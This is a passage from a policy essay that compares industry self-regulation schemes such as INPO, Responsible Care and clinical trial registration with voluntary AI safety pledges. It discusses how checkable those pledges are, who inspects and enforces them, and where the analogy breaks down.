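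In a separate paper, Arcot and Bruno sorted companies by the reasons they gave for departing from the code. Companies that departed for genuine reasons specific to their circumstances performed better than all the others, including those that complied in full. Anyone who treated every departure as a sign of bad management would have misjudged some of the best companies in the sample.

Arcot and Bruno had to judge which reasons were genuine, and they measured financial performance, which is not the same as good governance. Success may also have come first, because a profitable company feels freer to ignore a rule that doesn't suit it. Still, the explanations contained information that a list of compliant companies would have left out.

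### What separated substance from paperwork

| Standard | What staying out meant | Who checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | little direct loss | members themselves, then auditors from 2005 | no faster cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | risk of losing insurance | INPO staff and people from other nuclear companies | large safety gains, but no comparison group |
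| Trial registration | leading journals refused the paper | journal editors, unevenly | 73% more registered trials in five months and, in one group of trials, far fewer positive results |
| ISO 14001 | some large buyers refused the supplier | auditors whom the factory paid | lower emissions in some studies, depending on how well factories applied it |
| UK governance code | a public explanation | shareholders | more compliance, but many empty explanations |

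The clearest successes involved conduct that someone could check. A register shows whether a trial was listed before its first patient enrolled, and a reactor's emergency shutdowns are easy to count. Responsible Care asked for continuous improvement, which almost any company could claim. Some AI practices, such as publishing a safety framework, are easy to check, but limits on access to model weights are not. AI also has no general register of planned safety tests. If developers had to list each dangerous-capability test before running it, readers of a model card could tell which results were missing.

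Inspection helped when inspectors looked at the conduct itself. INPO's teams watched operators at work, whereas auditors for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program confirmed that a management system existed. The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for could likewise confirm only that a developer has internal controls, or they could follow INPO's approach more closely by trying to break the safeguards and watching how staff respond.

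Good inspection also takes a lot of people. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 others on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Together, that is about five times the 72 people working on regulation and AI safety at the EU's AI Office, though INPO also works with plants abroad. INPO pays its experts as much as the industry would, which few government agencies can do.

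A standard also needs some way to deal with members that ignore it. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone can coerce the minority that would otherwise take advantage of them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The White House accord and the Paris Call have no known penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments. The EU's code is stronger here because the AI Office can enforce the law behind it.

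It matters who applies the pressure. The nuclear insurer loses money if a plant has an accident, so it would gain little from a plant that was a member in name only. A journal that publishes a misleading trial damages its reputation, though evidently not enough to make every editor check. Ford wanted its suppliers to have a certificate and had less reason to care what happened afterwards. In AI, the most powerful gatekeeper is the US government, but it also has political aims, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. If developers insured one another against serious harm from their models, each would have a financial reason to want the others inspected.

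### A place to explain a refusal

The organisers of AI pledges could adopt the British approach by publishing the names of the companies they invited and asking each company that didn't sign to state which provisions it rejected, why, and what it did instead. If Microsoft already met most of the White House accord, it could have said so in September 2026 and named the line it objected to, and observers could have judged its reasons instead of guessing.

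The EU now comes closest to giving companies a formal place to explain themselves. It suggests a gap analysis to companies that reject its code, but the public may never see one. The White House accord and the Paris Call provide no formal place for explanations.

AI developers would probably give empty explanations too if nobody could reject them. The nuclear insurer applies a stricter version of the same idea. It lets a company leave INPO if the company can show how it will get equivalent oversight, and the insurer decides whether the plan is good enough. A large buyer of AI could similarly accept either a signature or evidence of equivalent safeguards. Careful companies that didn't sign could then clear themselves of suspicion with evidence that a careless company would have trouble producing.

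### Where the comparison breaks down

INPO's members had unusual reasons to cooperate. King and Lenox note that the members were few and that government regulation limited competition between them. A nuclear company therefore risked little by lending its best engineers to inspect another company's plant. There are even fewer leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and an engineer on loan from a rival might take valuable secrets back. Competition law can also limit how far companies may go in jointly punishing another company.

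AI models also change much faster than reactors. An inspection every two years makes sense for a plant that runs for decades on much the same equipment. In that time, an AI developer may replace its main model several times, and each new model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. INPO's experience with start-ups is a warning, since newcomers can fairly say that a standard built around familiar machines doesn't suit them.

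Perhaps the most important difference is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. The law made every large plant, in the Responsible Care programme or not, report its emissions in pounds, and without those reports economists couldn't have discovered that the programme wasn't reducing its members' pollution. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. California's compulsory incident reports are only a start for AI, because the threshold for reporting is so high. If the developers that sign pledges were improving more slowly than those that don't, nobody outside the companies would have the figures to show it.
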